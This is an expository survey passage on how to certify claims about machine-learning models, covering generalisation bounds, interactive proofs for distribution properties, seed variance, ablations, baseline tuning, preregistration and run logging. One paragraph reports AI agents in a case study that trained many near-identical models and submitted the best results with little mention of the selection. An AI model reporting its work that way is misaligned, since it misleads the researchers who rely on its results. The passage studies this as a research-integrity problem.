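Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied the method to models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. For one 8-billion-parameter judge, the smallest update takes 80 bits before further coding. On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled examples, they proved upper bounds of 16.9% to 22.6% on the error rates of five judges. A standard update takes 0.8 million to 28 million bits on the same data and gives a vacuous bound. The compressed judges' error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher.

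### Is it better to hold data out?

A held-out test can usually certify a model's accuracy without compression. Zhu and colleagues had at least 438,908 problems in every domain. If they had set aside 4,096 of them and tested the finished model once on each, Hoeffding's inequality would have guaranteed that its true accuracy was within about 2 points of the measured accuracy.

Lamb and colleagues directly compared PAC-Bayes bounds with held-out bounds. On their two smallest benchmarks, with 792 and 1,344 examples, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter by up to 0.27 and 0.24 when they held out very little data, but the held-out bound became tighter once they set aside about 10%. On a benchmark with 28,984 examples, holding out 1% was enough to make the held-out bound tighter, and on BeaverTails the two bounds never differed by more than 0.03. Bounds without a test set are therefore most useful when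 labelled data is scarce. They can also help explain *why* a model generalizes, which a test score can't.

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) shows how to certify a model without compressing or changing it. The researchers train a simpler substitute that has a good bound on its own expected error, then measure how often the two models disagree on new, unlabelled examples. Whenever the original model is wrong, either the substitute is wrong too or the two disagree. The original's expected error is therefore at most the substitute's expected error plus the rate of disagreement, and the researchers can put upper bounds on both. This suits fields where examples are plentiful but labels are expensive.

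Some bounds that sound similar are weaker. The one in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) covers only a fixed, finite test set, and extending it to the whole source is still an open problem.

### When the model has seen the test

A held-out bound is valid only if the test examples had no influence on the model. Published test questions can leak into a language model's training data, which researchers call *contamination*. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop further. The leading models showed little or no drop, so contamination can distort comparisons between models as well as inflate individual scores.

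Compression bounds for a whole model avoid this problem because they assume that the model was trained on the data. The length of the compressed model file limits how much the model could have memorised. Lotfi and colleagues could therefore compute bounds for the LLaMA models without knowing what Meta had trained them on.

Bounds for fine-tuning lose this advantage because they count only the bits in the update. The original model has to be independent of the examples, or it may already have memorised some of them, which the bound wouldn't count. Lamb and colleagues state this condition and say they are not aware of their benchmarks being in the original models' training data. Zhu and colleagues used public collections, some of them years older than Qwen3.5-4B, so the model may well have seen some of the problems. A precise figure such as "at most 22.6%" therefore depends on what was in training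 data that outsiders usually can't inspect.

### When the source changes

A bound doesn't apply to examples from a different source. Lamb and colleagues require that the chatbot's weights, its instructions, its method of choosing words and the mix of user prompts stay the same after certification. A developer who updates the chatbot has to calculate a new bound for the judge, even though the judge hasn't changed.

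People often rely on an assumption to apply a test result to data unlike the test set. Suppose a test set is 90% daytime photographs and 10% night-time photographs, and a model gets 3% of the daytime ones and 23% of the night-time ones wrong. Its overall error is 5%. A customer whose photographs are half daytime and half night-time can calculate an expected error of 13%, but only by assuming that the error within each group stays the same. If the customer's night-time photographs come from a cheaper camera, the actual error could be much higher.

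The original test set can't be used to check the assumption that a model's error rate will be the same on photographs from a customer's camera. The same test set could have been drawn whether that camera makes no difference or doubles the error at night, so any calculation based on it gives the same result in both cases. Unlabelled photographs from the customer would show whether they look different from the test photographs, but not whether the model gets more of them wrong.

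Labelled examples from the new source solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues prove that if researchers chose the model without using these examples, a Hoeffding-type bound is enough, whatever the length of the model's file. With 10,000 of the customer's photographs, correctly labelled, the margin would again be 1.2 percentage points. But nobody can collect labelled examples from next year, so a claim about a model's future performance always includes an assumption about how the world will change.

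## Checking a statistical claim made by an untrusted party

A held-out test shows readers how well a model does on new data only if they trust whoever drew the examples. Often the party making a claim has far more data than the people who want to check it. For example, a company that sells customer records might claim that they are very varied. A buyer who could collect enough records to confirm this would have little need to buy any. Theorists have studied whether the company could prove such a claim to a distrustful buyer who has only a small sample.

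### Proofs about a distribution

A *distribution* gives a probability to each of *k* possible outcomes, such as a million possible records. The prover knows all the probabilities. The verifier knows only the list of possible outcomes and can draw random samples. They exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the claim that the distribution has a certain property. Chiesa and Gur (2018), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, made completeness and soundness precise for such a protocol:

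- **Completeness:** if the distribution has the property, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept with a probability of at least 2/3.
- **Soundness:** if the distribution is at least ε away from every distribution with the property, the verifier rejects with a probability of at least 2/3, whatever the prover does.

The distance is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Suppose one distribution is uniform on a million records, meaning that all are equally likely, and another is uniform on only half of them. The distance is 0.5, because the missing half has a probability of 0.5 under the first and 0 under the second. Soundness doesn't cover distributions that lack the property but are less than ε away from having it, because a small sample can't reliably distinguish them from distributions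 that have it. Repeating the protocol makes both kinds of error as unlikely as the verifier wants.

### Why a prover can't help with uniformity

Suppose the prover claims that *k* = 1,000,000 outcomes are all equally likely. A verifier working alone has to look for repeats. If only half of the outcomes can occur, each equally likely, and the verifier doesn't know which half, a single sample can't distinguish this case from the claimed one, but two samples are twice as likely to match. Among *s* samples there are about *s*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is about *s*²/(2*k*) if the claim is true and *s*²/*k* if only half the outcomes occur. With 100 samples, the expected number is 0.005 or 0.01, too small to tell the two cases apart. With 1,000 samples it is 0.5 or 1, and with 3,000 it is 4.5 or 9. The verifier therefore needs on the order of √*k* samples, or about 1,000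 for a million outcomes.

A prover who knows every probability might seem able to reduce this number. Chiesa and Gur proved that it's impossible:

1. If the claim is true, the distribution is the uniform one, which the verifier already knows completely. The verifier can therefore work out what an honest prover would send.
2. Suppose some protocol needs only a few samples. The verifier can run it alone and fill in the honest prover's messages.
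3. If the distribution is uniform, this solo run probably accepts, by completeness. If the distribution is far from uniform, the run probably rejects, because soundness covers every prover strategy, including this one.
4. The verifier has now tested uniformity without a prover, and that takes on the order of √*k* samples. The protocol must have used that many too.

The argument holds for messages of any length. It also applies to many other claims that are true of the uniform distribution, such as "nearly all of the million outcomes can occur".

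### What a prover can save

For other claims, a prover can help a great deal. Without one, estimating how many outcomes can occur (the *support size*) or how unpredictable they are (the *entropy*) takes on the order of *k*/log *k* samples. The simplest approach is to ask the prover for the probability of every outcome. The verifier calculates whether the listed distribution has the claimed property, then uses about √*k* samples to test whether the list is accurate. This works for any property, but the message is very long.

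Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, found a protocol for checking support size and entropy in which the number of samples, the length of the messages and the verifier's computing time all grow only slightly faster than √*k*. An honest prover in that protocol needed an impractical amount of computation, but Herman and Rothblum (2023), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, reduced this to little more than the computation needed to estimate the quantity.

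To get a trustworthy probability for each real sample, the verifier in the newer protocol mixes the real samples with outcomes picked at random from the full list and sends them all to the prover without revealing which are which. If the prover says that certain outcomes are twice as likely as average, they should appear about twice as often among the real samples as among the random picks. This comparison would not catch a prover who called every outcome average when the distribution was uniform on only half of them, because the frequencies would still fit. But the real samples would contain too many repeats, which the verifier needs about √*k* samples to notice.

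These figures describe how the number of samples grows, but omit powers of log *k* and of the required precision. With only a million outcomes, the practical saving could be small. The support-size protocol also assumes that every outcome that can occur has a probability of at least 1/*k*, because much rarer outcomes would not show up in a sample of reasonable size.

Some claims need far fewer than √*k* samples. Suppose the prover claims that at most half of the million outcomes can occur. In Chiesa and Gur's protocol, the prover lists those outcomes, and the verifier rejects the claim if any sample is missing from the list. If the distribution is at least 0.1 away from satisfying the claim, each sample has at least a 10% chance of being missing, whichever outcomes the prover lists. With thirty samples, the verifier catches the false claim about 96% of the time. The opposite claim, that nearly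 all outcomes can occur, needs about √*k* samples.

### Proving that data are not uniform

Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, point out that someone buying data rarely wants proof that it is uniform noise. A buyer is more likely to want proof that the data has some structure. They found that a prover can show that a distribution is *far* from uniform with a protocol whose number of samples doesn't depend on *k* at all. One round works as follows:

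1. The verifier secretly flips a coin. On heads, the verifier draws a real sample. On tails, the verifier picks one of the *k* outcomes at random.
2. The verifier sends the outcome to the prover but doesn't reveal the coin.
3. The prover guesses whether the outcome was a real sample, and passes the round if the guess is right.

The best strategy is to guess "real" whenever the outcome's true probability is at least 1/*k*. Let *S* be the set of these outcomes, *p*(*S*) its probability under the real distribution and *u*(*S*) its probability under the uniform one. The guess is right with probability

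½*p*(*S*) + ½(1 − *u*(*S*)) = ½(1 + *d*),

where *d* = *p*(*S*) − *u*(*S*) is the total variation distance between the two distributions. No other strategy does better, because every strategy amounts to choosing a set of outcomes to call real (perhaps at random), and no set gives a larger difference than *d*.

Suppose only 100,000 of the million outcomes occur, all equally often. Then *d* is 0.9, and an honest prover guesses right 95% of the time. If the distribution is actually uniform, the outcome contains no information about the coin, and any prover is right 50% of the time. Over 20 rounds, a verifier who demands at least 15 correct guesses will accept an honest prover over 99.9% of the time and a dishonest one about 2% of the time. The verifier uses about ten real samples on average, and would need no more if there were a trillion possible outcomes.

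Proving that a distribution is far from uniform is much easier than proving that it is uniform. Without a prover, testing either claim is the same task of telling a uniform distribution from one that is far from uniform. A prover who claims there is a difference can show that they can tell the two distributions apart, which nobody could do if they were identical. To support the opposite claim, a prover would have to show that they can't tell them apart, and anyone can fake that by guessing at random. The verifier also can't play the honest prover's part when the claim is that there is a difference, because the right guesses depend on which non-uniform distribution is the real one.

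The coin has to stay secret, since a prover who saw it would always guess right. Chiesa and Gur proved a more general limit for *public-coin* protocols, in which the verifier sends only random bits unrelated to the samples. In such protocols, the number of samples multiplied by the number of bits exchanged must be at least on the order of the number of samples needed without a prover. Du, Dwork and colleagues (2026) report in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* that the best known public-coin protocol for claims such as entropy and support size needs about *k*^(2/3) samples, and that nobody knows whether √*k* is achievable. For a million outcomes, *k*^(2/3) is 10,000 and √*k* is 1,000, again ignoring the other factors.

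Canonne and colleagues extend the guessing game to other claims of difference. For example, a prover can show that two variables are not independent, or two competing sellers can show a buyer who wants varied training data that their datasets differ. But "far from uniform" is a weak claim, since a dataset in which half the entries are copies of one junk record would easily satisfy it.

### Is a model nearly the best of its kind?

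*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) applies the same approach to trained models. Suppose a client pays a company to train a model. A cryptographic proof built on sumcheck could show that the company carried out the agreed computation, but the model might still be poor because the data were skewed or the training got stuck, so the client would rather have proof of the model's quality.

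Their method, *PAC verification*, concerns a fixed class of models. The company submits a model *h*, and the client should accept it only if

error(*h*) ≤ (lowest error of any model in the class) + ε.

The client can estimate the left side with a small held-out test. The right side is much harder, because it concerns every model in the class, including ones that nobody has trained. If *h* has an error of 15%, it could be the best model possible or a very bad one. (If the client already knows that some model in the class makes no errors, the held-out test is enough.)

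The company therefore has to prove that no model in the class does much better. Goldwasser and colleagues show how with a simple class, rules that answer "yes" above some cut-off. Suppose a lender uses income alone to predict who will repay a loan. The company points out two groups:

- 10% of all applicants earn less than $30,000 and repay.
- Another 10% earn at least $40,000 and don't repay.

A cut-off of $30,000 or more gets everyone in the first group wrong, and a lower cut-off gets everyone in the second group wrong. Each group makes up at least 10% of applicants, so every cut-off has an error of at least 10%. The client only has to check the two groups' percentages on a random sample of applicants, and the size of that sample doesn't depend on how many cut-offs there are. If the company's rule has an error of 11%, the client knows it is within one percentage point of the best cut-off.

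Goldwasser and colleagues call this pair of groups a *certificate of loss*. Like the odd loop that proves a graph can't be coloured with two colours, it is a short piece of evidence that rules out every alternative at once. In general, though, such a pair is certain to exist only for about half of the best rule's error, so the client may learn only that the submitted rule's error is at most about twice the best rule's, plus ε.

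Checking takes fewer labelled examples than learning when the class of rules is richer. Suppose the lender sets a separate cut-off in each of *d* towns. Learning good cut-offs takes on the order of *d* labelled examples, but checking them takes only about √*d*. With 10,000 towns and a few hundred applicants, most towns don't appear in the client's sample, so the client can't check each town's certificate separately. The client instead tests whether the errors are spread across the towns as the company says, much as a verifier tests whether a list of probabilities is accurate. Without the company's help, even estimating the lowest possible error would take nearly *d* examples.

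### Where checking costs as much as learning

Checking a model doesn't always take fewer examples than learning one. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class of models for which the verifier needs about as many examples as the learner. In their hard case, every input has the label 1, but each model in the class labels exactly half of the possible inputs 0. The best model is the one whose mistakes fall on the rarest inputs, so the verifier can't recognise it without learning a lot about how common each input is.

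Saachi Mutreja and Jonathan Shafer later proved that, for every class, a verifier that knows nothing about the source of the data needs at least on the order of √*d*/ε² examples, where *d* is now the VC dimension of the class. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, matched this limit for models that answer "yes" on a fixed number of intervals. In their protocol, the prover sends the model and a complete description of the data source. The verifier uses samples to test whether any model in the class would have a noticeably different error on the real data than on the described data. If none would, the verifier can calculate the lowest error from the description, without more samples.

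For models that answer "yes" on *r* separate rectangles, the number of samples used in the protocol by Bun and colleagues grows roughly as *r*^(6/7), only slightly slower than the number needed for learning. They did not consider message length or the prover's workload.

A prover can also help a verifier who has only random examples. Some functions are easy to learn for someone who can choose inputs and look up their labels, but seem to be very hard to learn from random examples. Goldwasser and colleagues let the prover look up the labels for the verifier. The verifier includes some questions whose answers it already knows from its own random examples, and the prover can't tell which ones they are. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, further reduced the number of examples the verifier needs. If the class consists of functions that depend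 on only *j* of their input variables, and all inputs are equally likely, the verifier needs on the order of 2ʲ random examples, regardless of the total number of variables.

Gur and colleagues also found that a constant number of labelled examples is enough to solve the problem for any class if the honest prover has unlimited computing power and every input has one fixed label. Real companies don't have unlimited computing power, so most of this research requires the honest prover to be efficient too.

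### What the verifier has to bring

These protocols certify facts about a population that nobody has fully examined, so some statistical claims can be certified. But the guarantee is only probabilistic, and the verifier must specify the possible outcomes and the property in advance and have some samples that the prover could not have tampered with.

A distribution can have too many possible outcomes to test by ordinary sampling. If a medical dataset records 100 yes-or-no features for each patient, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, and testing whether they are all equally likely would take about 2⁵⁰ patients, or a quadrillion. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) gives the verifier stronger access by letting it draw samples from a chosen subset of the outcomes. The number of samples then grows only with a power of log *k*,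 where *k* is the number of possible outcomes, but someone trustworthy must be able to supply such samples.

Bun and colleagues weaken the claim instead. They ask only whether some simple rule, such as a small decision tree, picks out a group of patients that is more common than it should be. The number of samples needed then depends on how complex the rules are, and can be manageable even with 2¹⁰⁰ possible records. But the test may miss any difference that no such rule detects.

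Trusted samples are the hardest requirement to avoid. A verifier with no samples can't confirm anything about a distribution, because the prover can answer every message as if the data came from a different distribution, and the verifier couldn't tell. Canonne and colleagues criticise earlier protocols for assuming that a buyer already has √*k* entries from the dataset for sale. If the seller provided those entries, each new buyer would get a large part of the product before paying.

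They suggest that the seller could commit to the dataset in advance and let the buyer draw a handful of entries from it. For the guessing game, the seller must not find out which entries the buyer drew, or it could recognise them later and always guess right. Even a perfect version of this scheme would certify only what is in the dataset. To confirm that the records represent the company's actual customers, the buyer would need samples of those customers from another source.

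The guessing game sends some of the verifier's samples to a party the verifier doesn't trust, which is a problem if the samples are sensitive. Du and colleagues studied protocols that use *differential privacy*, which adds enough randomness that the messages reveal little about any one person. They proved that if the privacy requirement is very strict, secret coins no longer give one-round protocols a significant advantage over public ones.

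Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using PAC verification to replicate some scientific studies without repeating the whole experiment. A second laboratory would collect a small independent sample and use it, with the first laboratory's help, to check the first laboratory's conclusion. They stress that this would address only a few of the reasons studies fail to replicate. In machine learning, the known protocols cover classes such as cut-offs, intervals and functions of a few inputs. Nobody has a practical certificate of loss for large neural networks, so a group can't yet use this method to prove that its language model is nearly the best possible for its size.

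## Whether the method caused the gain in comparisons and ablations

A claim that a model improved *because of* a particular method or component means that the score would have been lower without that method or component, all else equal. Such claims are far more common than claims that a model is the best possible one, which few papers make.

The effect of a component is *Y*₁(*z*) − *Y*₀(*z*), where *Y*₁(*z*) is the score with the component, *Y*₀(*z*) is the score without it, and *z* is everything else about the experiment. Machine learning researchers can observe both scores by training the model both ways, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. But the researchers still have to keep *z* the same in both runs, which is hard.

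### What has to stay equal

Adding a component that has its own weights may change the starting values of the network's other weights, even when the seed stays the same. Researchers therefore usually have to compare averages over many seeds.

It's harder to treat two methods equally when choosing their settings. An *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and AdamW has long been the standard one for language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the best weight decay (a setting that pulls weights towards zero) is about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, another optimizer. Using the same value for both would handicap at least one. Researchers can instead tune each method separately with the same effort, but they could measure effort in trials, computing time or expert hours.

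The methods being compared can also use different amounts of computation. Wen and colleagues mainly counted how many tokens each optimizer needed to reach a given loss. The optimizers that needed the fewest tokens take longer per step, by up to 10% in a good implementation. An optimizer that needs 1.1 times fewer tokens but takes 10% longer per step saves no time.

The data and the software also have to match. If the group behind method A also cleaned its training data, the cleaning may have caused the gain. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran identical models on five computer clusters, and one model's accuracy on a short mathematics test varied by up to 8 percentage points. Another model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. A group that measures its own method but copies the baseline's score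 from an older paper can therefore find a gain where there is none.

### Luck with seeds

Suppose A and B are the same method under two names, and its score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A group trains A with ten seeds and reports the best result, but trains B only once. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported gain averages about 0.77 points. A will beat B ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the best.

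Now suppose A really is better, by 0.3 points. With one run each, B still comes out ahead about a third of the time. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. For 80% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, the group needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / 0.3² ≈ 44

seeds per method. (The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%.) With five seeds per method, the power is only about 16%. The difference enters the formula squared, so about four seeds are enough to detect a gain of a full point.

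Even 44 seeds may not be enough if the runs share a source of luck. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much scores on five tasks vary for different reasons. The random choice of which examples to train and test on mattered most. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and repeating the search for good settings caused about as much as the initial weights. A group that tunes once and then changes only the seed carries the luck of that tuning into every run. If ρ is the correlation between runs and σ² the variance of a single run, the average of *k* runs has the variance

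σ²/*k* + ρσ²(*k* − 1)/*k*.

More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, any number of runs gives an estimate no more precise than two independent runs would. Bouthillier and colleagues found something close to this in practice. Up to a hundred runs that differed only in their initial weights were about as informative as two independent ones at best. Also varying the data split and the other random choices worked much better on some tasks. A hundred of these runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours when they also repeated the tuning each time.

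In their simulations, comparing one run of each method produced false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of worthwhile improvements. They recommend estimating how often A beats B in a random pair of runs, and counting A as better if the estimate is clearly above 50% and the true figure could plausibly be 75% or more. This reduced false positives to about 5% and missed improvements to about 30%. By that standard, the 0.3-point gain above is too small to matter, because A would win only about 66% of pairs.

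### What an ablation measures

Suppose a model scores 70 with neither of two components, X and Y, 75 with either one alone, and 76 with both. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two common ablation designs. *Leave-one-out* removes one component at a time from the full system, and *add-one-in* starts from the baseline and adds components one by one.

| Comparison | Points credited to X | Points credited to Y |
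|---|---|---|
| Remove one from the full system | 1 | 1 |
| Add X first, then Y | 5 | 1 |
| Add Y first, then X | 1 | 5 |
| Average of the two orders | 3 | 3 |

All four rows are correct, but which one is relevant depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to drop X from the finished system needs the first row, while someone who has neither component and can use only one needs to know that it would add 5 points. A paper that reports only the first row makes both components look nearly useless, although removing both costs 6 points.

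The *interaction* is 76 − 75 − 75 + 70 = −4. It would be zero if each component added the same amount with or without the other, and the full system would then score 80. Interactions can also be positive. If neither component helped alone but the two together raised the score from 70 to 76, removing either one would lower the score by 6 points, and their contributions in a leave-one-out study would add up to 12 points.

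Measuring every interaction among *k* components requires 2ᵏ versions of the system. Ten components require 1,024 versions, or about 45,000 training runs at 44 seeds each, so researchers have to choose which few to test. If they test ten useless components separately at the 5% level, they have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm unless they correct for the number of tests.

Researchers also tend to tune the full system and then reuse its settings for the versions with a component removed. Those versions might do better with their own settings, so reusing the full system's settings can exaggerate how much the component contributed.

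Ablations still help identify which parts of a complicated method matter. Papers on language-model reasoning have proposed many tricks for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested many of these tricks separately and found that two of them, combined with a plain version of a standard loss, were enough to make training effective.

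### How much tuning the baseline gets

Unequal tuning can create an apparent gain that running more random seeds won't remove. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Are GANs Created Equal?* for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images by trying to fool a second network. They gave seven versions the same tuning budget of 100 random combinations of settings on each of four datasets. Most versions could reach similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper. One newer version, WGAN-GP, was the best on photographs of faces but the worst on handwritten digits. A weaker version with a large tuning budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget. Lucic and colleagues therefore wanted papers to report the distribution of scores for a given budget instead of the best score.

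Wen and colleagues found the same problem in language-model training. Developers of new optimizers often said that theirs trained up to twice as fast as AdamW. Several of these comparisons took their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers, one setting at a time, until further changes stopped helping. None of the ten was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

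The ranking also depended on when they measured it. Muon was the best optimizer with less training data, but Kron and Soap overtook it when the data reached eight times the usual amount for the model's size. Loss curves sometimes crossed several times near the end of training, so someone comparing optimizers halfway through could pick the wrong one as best.

The figure of 1.1 is itself open to dispute. Wen and colleagues tuned thoroughly only up to about half a billion parameters and extrapolated the settings for the largest models from the smaller ones. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out how the settings should change as a model grows. Muon and two similar optimizers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters under these rules, but the advantage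 quickly disappeared when the rules were incorrect. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) also reports a lasting advantage for Muon, with AdamW needing 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens across most training lengths.

These estimates are very sensitive to tuning because loss falls slowly as computation increases. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the computation needed. They suspect that poorly chosen settings explain most of the disagreement, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

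Even if both groups attached perfect certificates for every run and score, they would still disagree about which settings give AdamW and Muon an equal chance at a model size where no one has the compute to try them all.

### Repeating the tests of reasoning models

AIME is an American mathematics competition that developers often use to test models' reasoning. The 2024 set has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a single trained model's scores on small tests like this one typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points across the random seeds used to sample its answers.

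They then retested published models under the same conditions, running each ten times on AIME. The table shows average scores, in percent, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the company DeepSeek and for four models that other groups trained from it with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's original | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
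| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but the retest showed no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a robust gain across benchmarks only for DeepScaleR.

Whether STILL-3's lead is significant depends on which sources of randomness we count. Its 6-point lead on the 30 problems from 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors if we imagine repeating the test with the same problems, which would normally count as significant. But averaging ten runs reduces only the randomness in a model's answers, not the luck of which problems are on the test. On the 30 problems from 2025, the lead shrank to 1.7 points.

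Other gains held up well. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models consistently helped. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for its starting model. Reinforcement learning also clearly improved models that had not been trained to follow instructions, but how impressive the gain looks depends on the baseline. Oat-Zero-7B scored 79.4% on 500 mathematics problems, which was 15 points above its starting model but 3.5 points below the version that the starting model's developers had trained to follow instructions.

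All of these retests used finished checkpoints. They show whether a particular model is better, but not whether training it again with a new seed would produce another good one.

### Runs that nobody reports

Two groups could publish bit-for-bit identical code, data, settings and checkpoints, all with seed 7, even if one group picked the seed in advance and trained once while the other tried seeds 1 to 10 and kept the best. Both releases would pass verification by replay or cryptographic proof. But readers should expect a new run, on average, to match the first group's score and to fall 0.77 points short of the second group's.

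Seeds are only one of the choices researchers can make after seeing results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many others, including switching to another model version, excluding inconvenient runs, and testing many metrics but reporting only the best. Each choice can be defensible on its own, and researchers may not think of it as cheating.

AI agents make this kind of selection easy. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no mention of the selection. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. Agents don't always do this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that a review of its agents' code and raw model calls found no hidden or misrepresented experiments.

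Someone who just wants a good model can sensibly keep the best of several attempts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) distinguishes this from ranking the methods that produced the attempts. In its tests of coding agents, a few attempts were enough to find a good program, but ranking the agents' configurations took tens of runs.

### Registering plans and logging attempts

With *preregistration*, researchers publish a time-stamped plan before an experiment. According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), the plan covers the hypotheses, the design and the analysis, and the final paper reports any departures from it. A group that has registered "ten seeds for each method, compare the averages" can't quietly report the best of ten. But it can run the experiment first and register it afterwards, or register several plans and publish only one, as *Preregistering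 NLP Research* (2021) acknowledges.

Suppose the group publishes its code, settings and plan before drawing its seeds from a public source of randomness, and then reports the result for every seed drawn. It can no longer use private runs to pick favourable seeds, so the expected gain from picking seeds falls from 0.77 points to zero. It can still use private runs to find a dataset that favours its method.

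Such a plan is harder to carry out than to write. For *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), researchers deposited their protocol and decision rules before generating any seeds, and meant to keep all results hidden until 60 training runs had finished. But their software evaluated each model as soon as it was ready, so they saw results before they corrected a denominator and reached a verdict. They disclosed the whole sequence and report that they made no changes to the scientific protocol in response to the results, but readers have to trust them on this, which the plan was meant to avoid.

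A plan doesn't show that the reported numbers came from the planned runs, and a log of attempts addresses that gap. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) presents K-Veritas, a tool that a researcher starts together with the training program. It records the code, output and hardware use, and an independent server signs a fingerprint of the record. The server also counts every run under the tool, including failed and interrupted ones. One public record, for a small language model that took 2 hours and 23 minutes to train, lists one run, with none failed or interrupted.

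A researcher could still train ten models without K-Veritas and then repeat the best one with it. If training is repeatable, the signed record would show the lucky score and a run count of one. Keita and Homan acknowledge that K-Veritas does not cover runs made outside it, and SciCheck's public ledger has the same limit. The expense of training limits how many secret repeats are plausible for the largest models, but not for the small models on which researchers test many new ideas.

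Journals and conferences could also ask for ordinary logs. *Position* (2026) proposes that authors submit logs with their papers and that reviewers compare them with the reported numbers. It would make logs for ablations optional, even though ablations are often the main evidence that a particular component caused the gain.

Readers who can repeat an experiment with new seeds and a retuned baseline can check whether the gain remains without knowing the experiment's history. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) extends this idea to data analysis. AI agents carry out many reasonable analyses of the same data, and readers judge the published result by where it falls among them. This limits how much selective reporting can mislead readers, though someone still has to decide which analyses count as reasonable.

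### Do large effects and adoption solve the problem?

Many researchers would reply that this matters little for important discoveries, because a large effect shows up even in a sloppy experiment and other groups soon abandon methods that don't work.

A large gain is strong evidence against luck with seeds. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a seed lucky enough to add 2.5 points, or five standard deviations, turns up about once in 3.5 million runs. A large gain is much weaker evidence against an unfair comparison, since Wen and colleagues doubled training speed just by correcting AdamW's learning rate.

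Adoption does provide evidence. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. That would be hard to explain if Muon worked only in small experiments. Wen and colleagues noted in 2025 that most of the other new optimizers were not widely used in large-scale training, despite their large reported speedups.

But bad practices spread through adoption too. The weak AdamW baseline persisted because one paper after another reused it. Researchers can also build on a result before anyone has checked it. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs of AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the results that the agents took for improvements, only 16% beat the best result so far, but the agents built later experiments on 91%. These agents were following up their own work, so independent laboratories may be more careful.

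Adopters also test a whole package under their own conditions. A company that switches to Muon and gets a good model learns that Muon is good enough for its purposes. To learn whether Muon's advantage over AdamW is 1.4x, 1.1x or nothing, it would also have to train a comparable model with a well-tuned AdamW.

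## Scaling laws as fitted curves and as predictions

A laboratory that can't afford to train a very large model with each of two methods can instead train a series of small models with each, fit a curve to each method's losses and extend the curves to the larger size. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that the loss falls predictably as the model, the dataset and the computation grow. It follows a *power law*, which is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes.

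The most common formula comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

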